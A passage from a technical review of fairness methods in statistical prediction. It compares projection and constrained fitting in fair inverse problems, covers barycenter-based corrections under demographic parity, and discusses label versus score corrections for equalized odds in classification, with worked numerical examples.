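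In the voucher example the two methods still agree. If half the applicants win a voucher, 35% attend private schools. Correcting the finished solution gives 0.65 × 61 + 0.35 × 66 = 62.75 for everyone. Estimating under the constraint gives the single number that best fits the averages of 62 and 63.5, which is also 62.75. Adding a second characteristic is enough to make the two answers differ.

Suppose φ is linear in family income and school type, each measured in units that make its true coefficient 1, so φ = (1, 1). Among applicants, the two characteristics are uncorrelated and have the same variance, 2. Ordinary distance between coefficients is then proportional to distance between predictions. The instruments, however, move the two together, as a family grant might do if it raised income and also made private schools affordable. The parts of income and school type that the instruments predict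 each have variance 1, and their covariance is 0.5. This gives

$$K^*K=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.5\\0.5&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Fairness requires the coefficient on school type to be 0. Projection deletes that coefficient and leaves the other alone, which gives (1, 0). Constrained fitting chooses the income coefficient b that minimizes the misfit

$$\|K(\varphi-g)\|^2=(1-b)^2+(1-b)+1,$$

which is lowest at b = 1.5. In the variation that the instruments produce, higher income goes with private school, so income takes over half of the forbidden coefficient.

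| Estimate | Coefficients (income, school type) | Misfit | Squared distance from φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | (1, 1) | 0 | 0 |
| Projection | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Constrained fit | (1.5, 0) | 0.75 | 1.25 |
| Penalized fit, weight 0.75 | (1.25, 0.5) | 0.1875 | 0.3125 |

Each fair answer is best by a different measure. A university would choose the projection if it wants to retain the true effect of income on results, and the constrained fit if it wants fair predictions that come closest to the average results at each value of the instruments.

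The preprint mixes up these two answers in its linear example (Example 4.1). Let β be the coefficients on the other characteristics, X, and γ those on S, and let A contain the coefficients from regressing the instrument-predicted part of S on that of X. The preprint states that projecting under irrelevance gives β + Aγ, but projection only deletes γ, so it gives β. Constrained fitting gives β + Aγ. In the numerical example A is 0.5, so the printed formula gives 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. Example 4.2, which continues this one, describes the constrained estimate as leaving S out of the second stage of the instrumental-variable fit, which also produces β + Aγ.

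Constrained fitting has the same algebraic form outside inverse problems. Its limit is

$$\varphi_K=(PK^*KP)^{-1}PK^*r,$$

where the inverse is taken within the fair set. The optimal fair predictor of Wei and colleagues has this form too, with a matrix-like summary of how the features vary together in place of $K^*K$. In both formulas P stands on either side of the operator, before the inversion. Applying P only after the inversion gives the projection.

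### The path of a growing penalty

For partial fairness, the third estimator of Centorrino and colleagues adds a penalty to the fit:

$$\hat\varphi_{\alpha,\rho}=\arg\min_{\varphi}\;\|\hat r-K\varphi\|^2+\alpha\|\varphi\|^2+\rho\|F\varphi\|^2
=(\alpha I+\rho F^*F+K^*K)^{-1}K^*\hat r .$$

One might expect it to move from the unconstrained estimate towards the nearest fair function as ρ grows. It moves towards the constrained answer instead. In the two-coefficient example, with α negligible, the penalty on the squared second coefficient gives

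$$(1.5-0.5t,\;t),\qquad t=\frac{0.75}{0.75+\rho}.$$

At ρ = 0 the estimate is (1, 1). At ρ = 0.75 it is (1.25, 0.5), so the second coefficient has halved. As ρ goes to infinity, the estimate moves along a straight line toward (1.5, 0). The income coefficient therefore starts to rise as soon as fairness is given any weight.

Penalizing the correction gives a different path from penalizing the fit. Minimizing the squared distance from φ plus ρ times the squared second coefficient gives (1, 1/(1 + ρ)). The income coefficient stays at 1, and the solution approaches the projection (1, 0) as ρ grows. Two universities that each halve the coefficient on school type will therefore publish different rules if one penalizes the fit and the other penalizes the correction.

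To choose ρ, Centorrino and colleagues propose minimizing

$$\|\hat\varphi_{\alpha,\rho}-\hat\varphi_\alpha\|^2+\varsigma\,\|F\hat\varphi_{\alpha,\rho}\|^2,$$

where ς expresses how much the decision-maker cares about fairness. In the example this selects ρ = 0.6 for ς = 1 and ρ = 1.2 for ς = 2. The rule combines the two distances. The estimator trades fairness against misfit, which it measures through K, but the rule for choosing ρ trades fairness against the ordinary distance from the unconstrained estimate. It selects a point on the path to the constrained answer by a standard under which the projection would be the better endpoint.

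### When the two targets coincide

Write $\varphi=P\varphi+(I-P)\varphi$, a fair part plus an unfair part. Subtracting one target from the other gives

$$\varphi_K-P\varphi=(PK^*KP)^{-1}PK^*K(I-P)\varphi ,$$

so the routes agree exactly when

$$PK^*K(I-P)\varphi=0 .$$

The two routes agree only if, once K has acted on both, the unfair part is orthogonal to every fair function. No fair function can then help reproduce the unfair part's contribution to r, so the constrained fit leaves the fair part unchanged. In the example, the unfair part is (0, 1) and the product is (0.5, 0), which is why income gains weight. If the covariance in $K^*K$ were 0 instead of 0.5, both routes would give (1, 0).

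The stronger condition $K(I-P)\varphi=0$ is sufficient for the routes to agree but not necessary, although the preprint presents it as necessary (its equation 9). With zero covariance, K does not map (0, 1) to zero, yet the two answers are the same. They are also the same in the voucher example, because averaging a constant over people with the same instrument returns that constant, which stays orthogonal to the unfair part. Centorrino and colleagues assume that K never maps a non-zero function to zero, since otherwise r would not determine φ. Under that assumption, the stronger condition holds only if φ has no unfair part and needs no correction, so requiring it would make agreement uninteresting.

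The same tension affects the paper's illustrative case, in which S is independent of the instrument W among people with the same X. W then provides no information about S beyond what X provides, so it cannot be used to identify a separate effect of S. The original equation therefore has many solutions, and the assumption of a unique φ fails.

### Rates of convergence to different targets

How fast each estimate approaches its target depends on the noise and on how much of φ lies in patterns that K shrinks almost to zero. Let δ be the squared size of the error in $\hat r$, which falls as the sample grows. The preprint first defines $\delta_n$ the same way, but it writes the noise term in its rates as $1/(\alpha\delta_n)$, which would grow as the noise vanished. The rates make sense if $\delta_n$ there means the reciprocal of the noise level, so in terms of δ the noise term is δ/α.

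The second quantity is a smoothness index β between 0 and 2. A function has smoothness β if its component along each pattern is no larger than about $\sigma^\beta$, where σ is the fraction of the pattern that remains after K is applied. (Precisely, the squared ratios of the components to $\sigma^\beta$ must have a finite sum.) A higher β means that less of φ lies where the instruments are uninformative. The limit of 2 comes from Tikhonov regularization. Other methods, such as repeated Tikhonov regularization, can use greater smoothness.

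For the projected estimate, Theorem 4.1 gives

$$\|P\hat\varphi_\alpha-P\varphi\|^2=O\!\left(\frac{\delta}{\alpha}+\alpha^{\beta}\right),$$

where O(·) means "at most a constant times". The first term is magnified noise, and the second is what the penalty removes from φ itself. The proof takes the known rate for the unconstrained estimate and observes that projection never increases the distance between two functions. Setting the two terms equal gives $\alpha=\delta^{1/(\beta+1)}$ and a squared error of order $\delta^{\beta/(\beta+1)}$. At a noise level of $10^{-6}$, smoothness 2 gives an error of order $10^{-4}$, and smoothness 1 gives $10^{-3}$.

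Statisticians also use this property of projections outside fairness. *Smoothness-Penalized Deconvolution (SPeD) of a Density Estimate* (2022) estimates a probability density from noisy measurements, then projects the estimate onto a convex set known to contain the true density. The projection leaves the true density unchanged, so it cannot move the estimate farther from it. A fairness condition, however, usually excludes the true φ. The projected estimate then converges to Pφ, and more data cannot remove the remaining squared error of $\|\varphi-P\varphi\|^2$.

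For the constrained estimate, Theorem 4.4 gives

$$\|\hat\varphi_{\text{in}}-\varphi_K\|^2=O\!\left(\frac{\delta}{\alpha}+\alpha^{\min(\beta,\gamma)}\right).$$

Here β is the smoothness of the fair part Pφ, measured with KP instead of K, and γ comes from an assumption about the unfair part that the preprint labels E2. Read literally, E2 requires the unfair part to lie in a set of fair functions. Since the unfair part is also orthogonal to all fair functions, it would have to be zero, and the theorem as printed would apply only when φ was already fair. The proof uses a weaker condition, that the shift between the two targets, $\varphi_K-P\varphi$, has smoothness γ. This shift is a fair function, so the condition can hold when φ is unfair, and it always holds with finitely many coefficients and a unique solution.

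These rates do not show which route is more accurate, because the projected estimate's error is measured from Pφ and the constrained estimate's error from $\varphi_K$. In the two-coefficient example, these targets are (1, 0) and (1.5, 0), a squared distance of 0.25 apart. If the projected estimate had an error of order $10^{-4}$ and the constrained one an error of order $10^{-3}$, the gap between the targets would be far larger than either error, and it would not shrink with more data.

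The fairness constraint can also make the inverse problem easier, which the rates do not reflect. Suppose the error in $\hat r$ has variance v in every direction and α is zero. In the example, the income coefficient then has variance 1.33v after projection but only v under constrained fitting, because the constrained fit does not require separating the effects of income and school type. If the covariance in $K^*K$ were 0.99 instead of 0.5, the variance would be about 50v after projection and still v under constrained fitting. The targets would also be further apart, at (1, 0) and (1.99, 0), so the projection is noisiest when the choice between the targets matters most.

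With very noisy data, the constrained fit can come closer to the projection's target than the projection does. In the original example, the constrained fit's expected squared error around (1, 0) is 0.25 + v, which is smaller than the projection's 1.33v when v exceeds 0.75. A university that prefers (1, 0) on principle might still use the constrained fit if it had few records.

The penalized estimator approaches the constrained target as well. Theorem 4.5 gives the squared distance from $\varphi_K$ as

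$$O\!\left(\alpha^\beta+\frac{1}{\rho^2}+\frac{\delta}{\alpha}\right),$$

under further assumptions on how the fairness condition interacts with K. The new term $1/\rho^2$ is the part due to incomplete fairness. To prevent it from dominating, ρ has to grow as the noise falls. With smoothness 2 and noise $10^{-6}$, the best α is 0.01, and ρ = 100 brings the fairness term down to the same order as the others, $10^{-4}$. If ρ stays fixed, more data will not bring the estimate to $\varphi_K$ or to Pφ. It will settle at an intermediate point such as (1.25, 0.5).

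Theorem 4.9, which the preprint calls the "price for fairness", bounds the distance between the penalized and unconstrained functions for given α and ρ by a constant times $\rho/\alpha^2$. The "price" is how far the penalty moves the estimate, not how much accuracy is lost. The bound guarantees that a very small penalty changes the estimate very little, but it gives almost no information about strong penalties. For α = 0.01 and ρ = 100, the bound is a constant times one million, while the actual distance in the two-coefficient example never exceeds about 1.1.

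### A simulation with 1,000 people

Centorrino and colleagues compare their estimators on simulated data for 1,000 people in two groups. There is one characteristic X (the preprint calls it Z), which runs from −1 to 1, and one instrument W. The error raises X as well as Y, so X is endogenous, while group membership is unrelated to the error. The true functions are

$$\varphi(X,0)=3X^2,\qquad \varphi(X,1)=3X^2+1-5X^3 .$$

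The groups differ most at low values of X. At X = −1, the functions give 3 for group 0 and 9 for group 1. At X = 1 the order reverses, to 3 for group 0 and −1 for group 1. The true function violates both mean parity and irrelevance in prediction. K is estimated by averaging over people with similar values of the instrument, and α is chosen by cross-validation, which tests each candidate value on observations left out of the fit.

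Under mean parity, the constrained estimate looked best, with very similar distributions of predictions in the two groups. The projection penalized members of group 1 with low X and left the two distributions far apart. A correction in the plain mean squared distance would produce such a difference, because it moves everyone in a group by the same amount, which cannot change the shape of the group's distribution. The penalized estimate fell between the data and the constrained estimate.

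When predictions had to ignore S, the ranking reversed and the projection looked best. Centorrino and colleagues suggest this may be because X had a similar distribution in both groups, and they warn that the projection may behave differently when the distributions are not similar.

The evidence is thin. The results are curves on graphs, without figures for accuracy or unfairness, and the predictions are for the same people whose data went into the fit. The comparison also judges the estimates by how similar the two distributions look, although neither method is designed to make them similar. The comparison does show that the two methods can differ visibly at an ordinary sample size, and that neither is better under both fairness conditions.

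### Later work on fair inverse problems

Good instruments are rare, and an organization that buys a scoring system often cannot refit it. Brotto and colleagues, two of whom also wrote the earlier preprint, consider a finished model whose score is the sum of a fair score $\varphi^*(x)$ and a bias that depends on x. They are mainly concerned with continuous sensitive attributes such as age or financial status, for which there are no separate groups to compare. Instead of instruments, they use expert knowledge of the distribution that fair scores should have in the population and of the correct fair scores for a small number of people. One of their examples is an insurer whose model gives too many high risk scores in a small town. Interviewers would assess a few residents in detail, and the method would use those assessments to correct everyone else's score. Their tests use synthetic data.

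This changes what the correction means. In the earlier framework, the true φ may itself be unfair, as when private schools really do raise results, and fairness requires moving away from it. Brotto and colleagues define the unbiased function as the fair one, so removing the bias also achieves fairness. If the experts are right, fairness does not reduce accuracy when data are unlimited. If they are wrong, the method reproduces their errors, and no instrument is available to reveal them.

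*Extending Fair Null-Space Projections for Continuous Attributes to Kernel Methods* (2025) also deals with continuous attributes, but in ordinary regression without instruments. It builds on a technique by Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) that finds a direction in the data that predicts the sensitive attribute, then projects the data onto the space without that direction. The paper extends this to kernel methods, which fit curved relationships using very many, possibly infinitely many, derived features. Although the method uses a projection, a model fitted to projected data resembles the constrained route, because the projection comes before the fit, as it does when KP replaces K. The remaining features can therefore take over some of the weight of the deleted direction, as income did in the example.

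Image restoration is a different kind of inverse problem, in which the unknown is a clean image and the data are a blurred or noisy copy. *Perceptual Fairness in Image Restoration* (2024) measures whether restored images are equally faithful for every group by comparing the distributions of restored and true images within each group. In a toy example, a normally distributed signal receives an equal amount of normal noise, and the sensitive attribute is whether the true signal is at least 1. Three common restoration methods, including the one with the lowest mean squared error, treat the two groups unequally by this measure. Fairness here concerns reconstruction quality, as equalized odds concerns error rates, so a linear condition like $F\varphi=0$ does not capture it.

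## Regression when every group must have the same distribution of predictions

Under demographic parity, the average of two fair predictors can be unfair, so the set of fair predictors is not convex. With squared loss, the best fair predictor is still the one nearest to f\*, but no linear operator can find it, whereas one can under mean parity.

The problem still has an explicit solution for group-aware predictors and squared loss, which Chzhen et al. and Le Gouic et al. found independently in 2020.

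### Matching people by rank

The quantile function Q(t) of a group gives the score below which a share t of the group falls, so Q(0.5) is the median. The squared *2-Wasserstein distance* between two distributions of scores, μ and ν, is the mean squared difference between their quantile functions:

$$W_2^2(\mu,\nu)=\int_0^1\big(Q_\mu(t)-Q_\nu(t)\big)^2\,dt .$$

More generally, the distance is the smallest average squared change in score needed to turn one distribution into the other. When scores are single numbers, keeping everyone in order achieves this minimum. Suppose two people with scores a < b must move to scores c < d. The sum of their squared changes is 2(b − a)(d − c) smaller if a moves to c and b to d than if a moves to d and b to c, so removing a crossing always reduces the average.

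The *barycenter* of several groups is the distribution ν with the smallest weighted sum of squared distances to them, $\sum_s p_s W_2^2(\mu_s,\nu)$, where $p_s$ is the share of group s in the population. The formula for the distance splits this into a separate problem at each rank t, which is to find the number closest to all the groups' scores at that rank. For squared differences, that number is the weighted mean:

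$$\bar Q(t)=\sum_s p_s\,Q_s(t).$$

Quantile functions never decrease, so their average $\bar Q$ never decreases either and is a valid quantile function. Averaging them repeats the graph-paper calculation for mean parity at every rank $t$, moving the point $(Q_1(t), Q_2(t))$ to the diagonal. This works because demographic parity is a linear condition on quantile functions, even though it is nonlinear in the predictors.

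### The best fair predictor

Let $F_s$ be the distribution function of f\* in group s, so that $F_s(f^*(x,s))$ is a person's rank within the group. The best fair predictor is

$$g^*(x,s)=\sum_{s'}p_{s'}\,Q_{s'}\big(F_s(f^*(x,s))\big).$$

The method finds a person's rank in their own group, looks up the score at that rank in every group, and averages those scores, weighting each by its group's size.

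To see why this is optimal, take any fair predictor g and let ν be the common distribution of its predictions. Within group s, replacing f\* by g is one way of turning $\mu_s$ into ν, so it costs at least as much as the cheapest way:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f^*-g)^2\mid S=s\big]\ge W_2^2(\mu_s,\nu).$$

Averaging over the groups shows that the excess risk of g is at least $\sum_s p_sW_2^2(\mu_s,\nu)$, which is smallest when ν is the barycenter. The predictor g\* reaches that minimum because it moves each group to the barycenter in rank order.

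The lower bound holds however g uses the characteristics X, so no constrained fit can do better than g\*, even with unlimited data. g\* uses X only through the score f\*, so it is a transformation of finished scores. Le Gouic and colleagues extend the argument to every fairness condition that depends only on the distribution of predictions in each group.

The price of fairness is the weighted sum of squared distances to the barycenter $\bar\nu$:

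$$\min_{g\ \text{fair}}R(g)-R(f^*)=\sum_s p_s\,W_2^2(\mu_s,\bar\nu).$$

Chzhen and colleagues illustrate the formula with salaries. Suppose a minority makes up 20% of a company's staff, and the market salary at some rank is $40,000 for the minority and $50,000 for the majority. Under the formula, a minority employee and a majority employee at that rank each receive $48,000. The pair costs $6,000 more, but the total payroll stays the same because there are four majority employees for every minority employee. Chzhen and Schreuder (2020), in *A minimax framework for quantifying risk-fairness trade-off in regression*, prove that the average prediction never changes when the weights are the group shares.

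The weights can also differ from the group shares. Equal weights would pay both employees $45,000. Weights inversely proportional to group size would pay them $42,000, which moves the majority employee's salary most of the way to the minority employee's. Either weighting may suit some purpose, but only weights equal to the group shares minimize the expected loss over the actual population.

### An example with uniform scores

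If two groups are of equal size, with scores spread evenly from 0 to 1 in the first and from 1 to 3 in the second, their quantile functions are t and 1 + 2t. Their average is 0.5 + 1.5t, so the common distribution is uniform from 0.5 to 2.

A person who scores 0.4 in the first group has rank 0.4. The person at that rank in the second group scores 1.8, and both scores move to 1.1.

At rank t the scores are 1 + t apart and each moves half that distance, so the price is

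$$\int_0^1\frac{(1+t)^2}{4}\,dt=\frac{7}{12}\approx0.583 .$$

Most of this added squared error comes from equalizing the means. The group averages are 0.5 and 2, so mean parity alone requires moving every prediction by 0.75, which adds 0.5625. The remaining 0.021 comes from equalizing the spread, which is a small addition but matters when a cutoff is applied. Under mean parity, the first group's predictions run from 0.75 to 1.75 and the second group's from 0.25 to 2.25, so a cutoff of 1.75 admits a quarter of the second group and nobody from the first.

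### Tied scores

The theorem assumes that the scores f\* have a density within each group. This rules out *atoms*, which are scores held by a positive share of the group. Without atoms, each score has a definite rank, and two people in the same group with the same score receive the same prediction.

When a positive fraction of a group shares exactly the same score (an atom), the best correction may have to randomize. Suppose everyone in one group has a score of 0.5, while in a second group of equal size half have 0 and half have 1. Averaging the quantile functions gives a common distribution with half the people at 0.25 and half at 0.75. Because the members of the first group all have the same score, a correction that sees only scores and groups must assign each of them 0.25 or 0.75 at random, with equal probability. The mean squared change in the scores is then 0.0625. Without randomizing,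 the best correction predicts 0.5 for everyone, which doubles the mean squared change. Le Gouic and colleagues give the randomized version of the formula. Xu and Strohmer (2024) note in *On the (In)Compatibility Between Group Fairness and Individual Fairness* that randomizing brings no gain when the scores have densities.

### Moving part of the way

For partial fairness, Chzhen and Schreuder measure the unfairness U(f) of a predictor by the weighted sum of squared distances from its group distributions to their own barycenter. The unfairness of f\* is then exactly the price of full fairness. They prove that the most accurate predictor with at most a fraction α of this unfairness is

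$$g_\alpha=\sqrt\alpha\,f^*+(1-\sqrt\alpha)\,g^*,\qquad R(g_\alpha)-R(f^*)=(1-\sqrt\alpha)^2\,U(f^*).$$

$g_\alpha$ moves every prediction the same proportion of the way to its fully fair value. The proof uses the triangle inequality. The original group distributions are at least $\sqrt{U(f^*)}$ from any common distribution. A predictor whose group distributions are within $\sqrt{\alpha U(f^*)}$ of a common one must therefore be at least $(1-\sqrt{\alpha})\sqrt{U(f^*)}$ from $f^*$, and $g_\alpha$ is exactly that far.

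Halving the unfairness U adds only about 8.6% of the error that eliminating it would add. But U is in squared units, so halving it shrinks the difference between the groups at each rank by just 29%. Halving those differences corresponds to α = 1/4 and adds a quarter of the error that eliminating them would add, the same proportion as under mean parity.

Xu and Strohmer use the same path when they measure unfairness by the distances between pairs of groups. In their college admissions example, they average the predicted grades of men and women at each percentile, then move each applicant's predicted grade a chosen fraction of the way to that average. *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (2026) adapts this partial movement to causal definitions of fairness.

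An admissions office that applies cutoffs may care more about the *Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance*, which is the largest difference between two groups in the share above any cutoff. *Differentially Private Post-Processing for Fair Regression* (Xian, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves that the best predictor within a given tolerance on this distance is still a correction of f\*. But it moves different people. With a tolerance of 10 percentage points in the uniform example, the lowest-scoring tenth of the first group, including a person at 0.05, and the highest-scoring tenth of the second keep their original scores. Everyone else moves to the midpoint between their own score and that of someone in the other group whose rank differs by a tenth, so the person at 0.4 moves to 1.0.

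| Requirement in the uniform example | Price | Largest difference in the share above a cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100 points |
| Half of U | 0.050 | 76 points |
| Half the difference at each rank | 0.146 | 57 points |
| Tolerance of 10 points at every cutoff | 0.425 | 10 points |
| Equal means | 0.5625 | 25 points |
| Demographic parity | 0.583 | 0 points |

Requiring equal means reduces accuracy more here than the 10-point tolerance does and leaves a larger difference between groups at some cutoffs, but the tolerance leaves the group averages 0.285 apart. Chzhen and Schreuder defend their measure, U, by pointing out that multiplying every prediction by a large number widens the differences between groups but leaves the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance unchanged. That is a good reason to prefer U when the prediction is an amount, such as a salary. When the prediction only determines who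 passes a cutoff, the scale is irrelevant and the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance is the more natural choice.

### Transporting an imperfect estimate

In practice, a user has only an estimate $\hat f$ of f\*. Chzhen and colleagues use it to score people from each group, and these people's outcomes need not be known. They add a tiny random number to each score to break ties, then split each group's scores into two halves. One half is used to find a new applicant's rank, and the other to find the scores at that rank in every group.

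The corrected predictor is nearly fair no matter how inaccurate $\hat f$ is, because ranks are evenly distributed within every group by definition. The remaining unfairness comes from estimating the ranks on a finite number of people. However, the corrected predictor's accuracy does depend on $\hat f$, because the correction finds the fair predictor closest to $\hat f$, which may be far from the fair predictor closest to f\*.

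Suppose the estimate in the uniform example is 0.2 too high for everyone in the second group. The ranks are still right, but the common distribution shifts, so the fair predictions are 0.1 too high in both groups. The correction halves the error for the second group but introduces one for the first.

Errors in rank are harder to undo. If $\hat f$ swaps the scores of two members of the first group whose true scores are 0.2 and 0.8, they receive 1.7 and 0.8 after the correction instead of 0.8 and 1.7. The correction increases each error from 0.6 to 0.9 because it multiplies the differences between the first group's scores by 1.5.

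Rank errors are largest where many people have almost the same score. If half a group's scores lie within 0.01 of each other, an error of 0.01 in one person's score can move that person past half the group. Chzhen and colleagues therefore assume an upper limit on the density of scores in their accuracy guarantee, and they consider this assumption necessary. They also assume a positive lower limit, but they suspect that this is mainly a requirement of their proof rather than of the method.

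Several results bound the error of the corrected predictions. Xu and Strohmer use the triangle inequality to show that their root mean squared error is at most that of $\hat f$ plus the root mean squared size of the correction. Xian and colleagues bound how much the expected squared error of the corrected estimate exceeds that of the best fair predictor. When outcomes and predictions lie within a range of length one, the error in $\hat f$ contributes at most five times the average absolute difference between $\hat f$ and f\*, and estimating the score distributions adds further terms. *Meta Optimality for Demographic Parity Constrained Regression via Post-Processing* (2025) proves that correcting a suitable conventional estimate can achieve the best possible worst-case accuracy under demographic parity, with a rate that depends partly on how fast the transport map can be learned.

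The correction needs only the distribution of scores in each group, which also makes it easier to protect personal data. Xian and colleagues sort the scores into bins, add random noise to the counts, and compute the barycenter from the noisy histograms. Fewer bins make the predictions fairer but less accurate, and with a single bin everyone receives the same prediction.

### Putting parity into the fitting problem

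In-processing methods for the same task differ mainly in how they express demographic parity. Many penalize or forbid a difference in means or a correlation between predictions and the sensitive attribute. These conditions are easier to enforce than equal distributions but weaker, as the equal-means row in the table above shows.

*Fair Regression* (Agarwal, Dudík and Wu, 2019) constrains the whole distribution of predictions. It reduces the problem to a series of ordinary fitting problems without fairness constraints.

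The method first rounds predictions to a grid, which had 40 values in the experiments. Each prediction is then equivalent to a series of yes-or-no answers to the question "is the prediction at least z?", one for each grid value z. Each "yes" raises or lowers the loss by a known amount, and these amounts add up to the prediction's loss, apart from a constant. Demographic parity requires that each group's share of "yes" answers at each z differ from the overall share by no more than a chosen slack.

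The algorithm then alternates between increasing the penalties on the conditions that the current predictor violates and fitting a new model to data whose costs include those penalties. The final predictor uses one of the fitted models, chosen at random, for each prediction. If the fitting step finds the best model each time, the expected loss is close to that of the best fair predictor of this randomized kind, and both the gap and the excess unfairness shrink as the number of records grows. The exact version multiplies the size of the dataset by the number of grid values. Agarwal and colleagues also offer faster versions that use ordinary least squares or logistic regression, but these are heuristics without that guarantee.

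For group-aware regression with squared loss and no limit on the model, all this effort aims at an optimum that the barycenter formula already provides. It pays off when one of those conditions fails:

- The predictor may not use the group label. The formula needs the label to find a person's rank, whereas the reduction needs it only during training. *Costs and Benefits of Fair Regression* (2021) studies the trade-off between parity and accuracy when the predictor cannot take the label as input.
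- The loss is not squared error. For absolute error, the excess risk of moving a prediction depends on how the outcomes spread around the median, which the predicted median does not reveal. The reduction works for any loss that changes at a limited rate as the prediction changes, provided outcomes and predictions are bounded.
- The model has to keep a certain form. If a regulator requires a linear scorecard, the barycenter formula will usually bend it, while the reduction can search among linear models, although its random choice between several of them may be unwelcome too.
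- The fairness condition involves outcomes. Agarwal and colleagues also treat *bounded group loss*, which caps the expected loss in every group. The scores alone do not show whether a predictor meets the cap.

The last condition differs from demographic parity because, with unlimited data and no limit on the model, f\* already has the lowest possible loss in every group. If f\* exceeds the cap, no other predictor based on the same information can meet it. Agarwal and colleagues therefore suggest using the condition as a diagnostic, since a failure may call for more data on the group or more informative characteristics.

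### Correcting the weights of a neural network

Zuo, Zhu and Khalili (2025), in *Post-processing for Fair Regression via Explainable SVD*, edit the weights of a trained neural network's second-to-last layer so that the layer's outputs have nearly the same means and covariances in both groups. Because the correction is in the weights, the network needs no group label when it makes predictions.

Zuo and colleagues use the *singular value decomposition* (SVD), which breaks a matrix into separate directions and gives the strength of each, its singular value. They multiply the layer's weight matrix by a second matrix, built from the difference between the groups' average inputs. The squared singular values of the product add up to the squared difference between the groups' average outputs, apart from a tiny constant. Shrinking the singular values shrinks that difference, and a formula gives the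 new values that change the layer's outputs least. A similar step handles the covariances. Finally, they refit the last layer to the true outcomes, so the method is partly in-processing.

If the layer's inputs are multivariate normal in each group, equal means and covariances across groups are enough for demographic parity. Other distributions can differ in shape even when their means and covariances match.

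Zuo and colleagues tested the method on law students' grades and on the COMPAS reoffending data, with race as the sensitive attribute. They hid the group label at prediction time, so the two methods based on barycenters had to use guessed labels.

| Method | Law school: squared error | Law school: KS distance | COMPAS: squared error | COMPAS: KS distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.055 | 0.376 | 0.185 | 0.256 |
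| Chzhen and colleagues | 0.061 | 0.267 | 0.403 | 0.271 |
| Xian and colleagues | 0.062 | 0.258 | 0.227 | 0.156 |
| Zuo and colleagues | 0.088 | 0.235 | 0.214 | 0.130 |

On the COMPAS data, the SVD method was both fairer and more accurate than the other two corrections. On the law school data, it reduced the Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) distance only slightly more than the other two did, and its squared error was over 40% higher. Zuo and colleagues call the trade-off there similar, which seems too favorable to the SVD method.

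The COMPAS result for the method of Chzhen and colleagues looks wrong, because predicting one half for everyone would be perfectly fair and give a squared error of 0.25 on a yes-or-no outcome. One possible cause is that the formula Zuo and colleagues print for this method leaves out the score from the person's own group. In the uniform example, this formula would give the person at 0.4 a prediction of 0.9 instead of 1.1, and the person at 1.8 a prediction of 0.2. If their code contains the same omission, we can learn little about the barycenter method from the comparison, even with guessed labels.

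## Classification: correcting labels and correcting scores

The barycenter formula for regression starts from a score, which every regression model provides. A university that buys a classifier may get only a "yes" or "no" for each applicant. Hardt and colleagues describe one correction for finished labels and another for scores, both aimed at equalized odds. The two corrections can give very different results even when the labels come from the scores.

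### Correcting finished labels

Suppose there are as many public-school applicants as private-school applicants, and half of each group would pass the test. A classifier admits 90% of the private-school applicants who would pass and 30% of those who would fail. For public-school applicants, the figures are 55% and 10%.

Hardt and colleagues draw each group as a point on a plane, with the false positive rate on the horizontal axis and the true positive rate on the vertical axis. The private-school point is (0.3, 0.9) and the public-school point is (0.1, 0.55). Equalized odds holds when the two points coincide.

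A correction that uses only the label and the type of school can reject everyone in a group, which moves the group's point to (0, 0), or admit everyone, which moves it to (1, 1). It can also reverse every label, which moves the private-school point to (0.7, 0.1). By choosing at random among these options and the original label, the university can reach any point in the parallelogram with those four corners, but no point outside it.

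Both groups have to end up at the same point, which must therefore lie in both parallelograms. Points further up and to the left are better, because they mean more right admissions and fewer wrong ones. The best common point here is (0.2, 0.6), where the line from (0, 0) to the private-school point crosses the line from the public-school point to (1, 1). To get there, the university keeps each private-school "yes" with probability 2/3 and turns each public-school "no" into a "yes" with probability 1/9. This raises the error rate from 23.75% to 30%.

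In general, the best label correction solves a linear program in the four probabilities that define it. The program's coefficients depend only on how often each combination of label, group and outcome occurs, so the university can solve it without the application forms. Under equal opportunity, which ignores false positives, the best correction leaves the public-school labels unchanged and keeps 61% of the private-school admissions, which gives an error rate of 29.6%.

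If a classifier is already close to fair, correcting its labels adds little error. Woodworth and colleagues prove that when the false positive rate and the true positive rate each differ between the groups by at most α, the correction raises the error rate by at most α. They prove this by moving both groups to the larger of the two false positive rates and the smaller of the two true positive rates. If the classifier does better than chance in both groups, each group can reach that point, and neither of its rates gets worse by more than α.

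### A label with nothing left to correct

The earlier example with the entrance exam shows what happens far from fairness. There, half of all students pass the test, and the type of school matches the result for 90% of them and the exam for 80%. (Private school "matches" a pass and public school a fail.)

The most accurate classifier admits every private-school applicant and no one else, which gives an error rate of 10%. It doesn't use the exam result because that result is never strong enough evidence to change a decision. A private-school applicant who failed the exam still has a 69% chance of passing the test, and a public-school applicant who passed the exam has only a 31% chance.

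This classifier puts private schools at (1, 1) and public schools at (0, 0). Both parallelograms shrink to the diagonal between those points, where a rule admits equal shares of the students who would pass and those who would fail. Every fair correction therefore admits everyone, no one, or applicants at random, and its error rate is 50%. Admitting applicants by the exam result alone also satisfies equalized odds, with an error rate of 20%.

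Woodworth and colleagues constructed this example for any ε below one quarter, where the sensitive attribute has an error rate of ε and the other feature has an error rate of 2ε. At ε = 0.01, the unconstrained classifier is wrong for 1% of students and the exam rule for 2%, but the corrected classifier is wrong for half.

A model can have this problem even if its output is a number. The *hinge loss*, which support vector machines minimize, penalizes a prediction unless it is on the right side of zero by a fixed margin. With unlimited data and no limit on the model, the best predictor under hinge loss takes only two values, one for "yes" and one for "no", so the information from the exam result is lost again. Woodworth and colleagues point out that strictly convex losses, such as squared loss, avoid the problem.

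### Correcting the score instead

If the university has the probabilities that the labels came from, it can recover the exam rule by setting one cutoff for each type of school, such as 0.8 for private schools and 0.2 for public ones.

| Type of school | Exam | Probability of passing the test | Cutoff of 0.5 for everyone | One cutoff per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private | Passed | 0.97 | Yes | Yes |
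| Private | Failed | 0.69 | Yes | No |
| Public | Passed | 0.31 | No | Yes |
| Public | Failed | 0.03 | No | No |

The error rate is 20%, and no rule that satisfies equalized odds can do better here. Discarding the score caused the entire increase from 20% to 50%. Within each type of school, the probabilities rank applicants by their exam results, and rounding them to "yes" or "no" at one half removes that ranking.

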